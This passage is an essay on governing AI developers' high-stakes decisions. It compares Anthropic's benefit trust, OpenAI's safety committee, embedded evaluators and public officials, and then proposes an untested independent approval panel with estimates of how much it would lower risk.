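The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted that the trust's appointees became a majority on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

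The trust's share in Anthropic carries no right to profits, so neither the trust nor its trustees would gain if the company's value rose by 20%. That is unusual. OpenAI's nonprofit, for example, owns about a quarter of the company it oversees. Anthropic calls the trustees financially disinterested but does not say the same of the directors they elect, and the directors would vote on a decisive action.

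The trust's power to bind the company is harder to assess. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive and can act only through the board. Suppose the trillion-dollar company had a trust like this and its management planned Option A, which stops all rivals. The trustees would have a week to learn of the plan and, if their four directors supported it, replace them. In that same week, the new directors would have to understand the plan and outvote the other three.

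Stockholders can also take the trust's power away. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of them could change the trust without the trustees' consent. It wanted this "failsafe" because the trust was an experiment. The required majorities were to rise as the trust gained power. The AI Lab Watch post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

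A later post from the same blog, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, described some protection for the trust in the charter at the time. Changing the trust's powers through the charter also required the votes of at least 75% of the board. On a board of seven, that means six directors, including at least three of the trust's four. If the current charter has the same rule, the trust is fairly safe from a charter change. But the separate agreement that governs the trust was unpublished, and the post mainly warned that stockholders might have more power under that agreement.

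Mowshowitz concludes from the 2026 filing that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Each continuing founder has one vote within the founders' company, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The seven founders each hold billions of dollars in shares, and employees own stock too, so the people who could overrule the disinterested trustees would have the most to lose if the trustees stopped a profitable action.

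The failsafe helps reassure investors. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same could happen at Anthropic. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told them it could not. A company that could not give this assurance might struggle to raise money. But the limits on the trust that reassure investors also make it less able to protect the public.

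The design may be weakest in the information it gives the trustees. Under the 2023 plan, they receive notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company, but Anthropic did not mention giving them their own technical staff. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. In October, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Both are experienced executives, but they would depend on Anthropic's researchers to tell them what a new system could do.

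The trust has also been slow to fill its own vacancies. Two of the first five trustees had left by April 2024, and *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* criticized the trust later that year for having replaced neither of them.

### Fried and Reiter on self-appointed guardians

Giving the trust more power would not necessarily make it a better judge. Fried and Reiter call people such as Anthropic's trustees and the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit "self-appointed mission guardians". These guardians can override investors but are "agents without principals", because nobody outside the group can replace them.

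They argue that a board can pay an executive for raising profits because profits are measurable, but no one can pay guardians for benefiting society because that goal is too open-ended. Removing guardians' financial stakes therefore takes away a bad incentive without supplying a good one, which leaves them free to do too little or too much.

OpenAI's 2023 board and the directors of Ben & Jerry's have been cited as examples of guardians who went too far. During the dispute over Ben & Jerry's sales in Israel, the brand's owner, Unilever, lost billions of dollars in market value, more than the brand itself was worth.

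Fried and Reiter see Anthropic's failsafe as a "kill switch" that limits this danger to investors. But they acknowledge that guardians whom investors can dismiss will more often do too little. Fortune (2026) reports that they consider Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, though not because it resolves the conflict between investors and mission.

Two failures are a small sample, and one of them was at an ice cream company. Fried and Reiter also note that mission-driven bodies control the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk without severe conflict. They attribute this to missions that largely match what investors want, so these successes are weak evidence that such a body could halt an AI developer's work for a year without severe conflict.

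But their objection is stronger against guardians who oversee a whole company than against a panel that answers one question. If the guardians' job is to decide what benefits humanity, outsiders have almost no way to tell whether they did it. Outsiders could much more easily check afterwards whether a panel was right that the company had shown an action met the conditions it published the year before. An outside authority could also appoint the panel's members and remove them for misconduct, so that they would answer to someone other than themselves or the investors.

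### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's nonprofit has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt the release of a system without first replacing any directors. This is a more direct power than Anthropic's trust has.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he gave his subjective probability of a catastrophic loss of control over AI as 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that the public should judge developers by behavior and results that outsiders can verify.

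He will also attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. This should let him hear about plans before they reach the committee.

Raj adds that Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and advises the US government on technology. To judge whether he is disinterested, the public would need to know whether he kept any OpenAI equity and which decisions he stays out of, both at OpenAI and in his government work. His statement doesn't mention equity or recusals. His strong views are not in themselves a conflict of interest, but critics of a halt could reasonably ask for other members who think the risk is lower.

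Even if no member of the committee owns shares, the nonprofit they serve does and would gain if the company's value rose. The members could not spend that money on themselves, but they could do a great deal of good with it, which is the same temptation a founder faces after pledging her shares to charity.

The committee can halt a release, but a developer could carry out Option A by using the system internally, without releasing it to customers. The committee would need explicit authority over internal use to be sure of stopping that.

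The committee gets its information largely from OpenAI's staff, who may have reason to keep quiet. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure which contacts with outside safety organizations were still allowed. They denied being the source of a press leak and acknowledged that other versions of events were circulating. The letter gives only their side, so it cannot show that OpenAI treated them unfairly. But even if every dismissal was justified, a committee member who relies on employees for warnings has to worry that they are afraid to speak.

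The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who attached conditions to OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, give the committee some outside support. They have no shares in the company and can go to court. But their conditions may not last. Fortune quotes a prediction that OpenAI could ask them to modify the agreement if its structure makes a stock market listing difficult. Altman has since given up the listing planned for 2026, so OpenAI has less immediate reason to ask, but it may do so if it tries to list again.

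### Experts who check the facts

Some outsiders could help without making the decision. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any claim by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Such a claim would have affected Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, so both companies had a financial stake in the panel's finding. It is unclear whether the provision is still in force.

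Such a panel lets people who don't profit from the answer decide a question of fact. But it could confirm that a system was AGI and still have no say in how OpenAI used it. The panel would be more useful for decisive action if it answered different questions. For Option A, the board would need to know how likely the system is to fail, how close the rivals are and whether anyone could reverse the action.

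Embedded evaluators are better placed to answer such questions. They work inside a developer but for an outside organization, so they can examine systems before the public hears about them and could report to a board within a day. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a commitment to host them even if its rivals don't. The weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 suggest that outsiders with good access can notice what employees miss.

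Evaluators' access can still depend on the company's goodwill. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, had been METR's technical contact when it investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. His dismissal may have had nothing to do with that work. But evaluators who need an employee to find the right records can suddenly lose that help, so their contract should guarantee access and give them their own accounts on the company's systems.

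Evaluators also have a reason not to upset a developer that pays them and decides whether to renew their contract. Financial auditing has long had this weakness. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, earned about $52 million from it in 2000, more than half for work other than the audit. Enron collapsed the next year. Developers could reduce the problem by paying into a common fund and letting someone else choose the evaluators or auditors.

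Evaluators also have no power to stop a developer, which could read their report, disagree with it and carry on. They can give independent information to a substitute decision-maker but cannot act as one.

### Public officials

Unlike a company's trustees, who can bind only their own company, a government can bind every developer in its territory. It could therefore require developers to get permission before acting, instead of letting any of them act alone. In the worked example, this kind of change reduced the danger most.

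Officials are also accountable to people outside the AI industry. Conflict-of-interest law already covers most US federal officials, though not the president, and governments have often exempted advisers they wanted.

Some governments have decided quickly when they had prepared. In 2008 the Federal Reserve could agree to rescue AIG the day after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy because it already had the legal authority to make emergency loans and staff who understood financial markets. An official who first had to ask Congress for authority over AI systems and then hire people to explain them could not decide between Options A and B in a week.

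A government can have an organizational interest of its own. If Option A stopped foreign rivals as well as domestic ones, it would give the developer's home country a great advantage. An official who owns no shares might approve it for that reason, and people abroad would bear the risk without any influence over her. Christiano thinks both domestic and international coordination would be needed to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. An international body would represent more of the people affected, but it would probably take longer to agree and could bind only the countries that joined.

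### A procedure that combines the useful parts

None of these substitutes has everything a board would need, but each is strong somewhere.

| Substitute | No stake | Power to bind | Independent information | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Strong | Through the board, unless others overrule it | Weak | Slow if it must replace directors |
| OpenAI's committee | The nonprofit owns about 26% | Can halt releases | Depends heavily on staff | Fast for a halt |
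| Embedded evaluators | Depends on who pays them | None | Strong | Fast |
| Public officials | Usually strong | Strongest, if the law allows it | Weak without technical staff | Depends on preparation |

The following procedure is a construction from these parts. No developer uses it, and nobody has tested it.

1. Well before any crisis, the developer lists in its charter the kinds of action that count as decisive. An outside authority, such as a court or an attorney general, appoints a panel of five people and two alternates.
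2. Panel members receive fixed pay in cash. While they serve and for ten years afterwards, they own no shares in AI companies or their main suppliers, and they accept no job, fee or donation from them. The same limits apply to any charity they run.
3. The panel hires its own technical staff, who have permanent access to the developer's systems, test results and employees. Either the company or these staff can report that a decisive action is near.
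4. The developer's executives and scientists answer the panel's written questions, but they don't choose the questions or see the draft decision.
5. A decisive action needs three votes out of five. Any single member can order a halt of up to three days while the others examine the evidence.
6. If the panel has not approved the action within seven days, the developer may not take it. A dangerous system stays off for up to 30 more days while the panel finishes its work.

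Paying five members and twenty technical staff $2 million each would cost $50 million a year, or 0.005% of the value of a company worth $1 trillion. Recruiting them would be harder than paying them. Many of the best candidates have worked for a developer and still own its stock, and the ten-year ban would deter people who expect to earn far more than $2 million a year in the industry. The panel might have to accept some members who know less about AI and would rely on the staff.

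The panel could refuse permission without the agreement of the company's employees. OpenAI's directors lost in 2023 partly because they could not run the company without its staff. A panel that refuses Option A needs the staff only to refrain from carrying it out. The developer could strengthen the refusal by requiring two digital keys to use its most capable system for such an action and giving one to the panel's staff.

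The default in step 6 favors whichever course is easier to reverse. In the trillion-dollar example, if the panel could not decide within the week, the company would not stop its rivals, and if the panel had halted the company's system as dangerous, the system would stay off for up to another month. Supporters of Option A would object that a reckless rival might finish its own system during that month, so waiting could be just as irreversible as acting. The panel can only partly meet this objection, by specifying beforehand what evidence about a rival would justify a faster vote. A default against action also gives opponents of the action a reason to delay the panel.

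How much the panel would help depends on how many developers can act. If only one can, and the five members make independent errors of the same size as in the worked example, the chance of a harmful action falls from 31% to 3%. If the company's leaders sold their shares instead, it would fall only to 16%. Panel members who rely on the same technical staff would share some errors, so the real benefit would be smaller.

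The procedure's main weakness is that it binds only the developers that adopt it. If one of the five developers adopts it and the others keep their bias, the chance that someone takes the harmful action falls only from 84% to 78%. If each of the five has its own panel, the chance is about 15%, because any of the five panels could make the mistake. With a single panel for all five, it is 3%. The developers most willing to volunteer are presumably the least likely to act rashly. Binding the others to a single panel would require a law and, if the developers were in different countries, an agreement between their governments.
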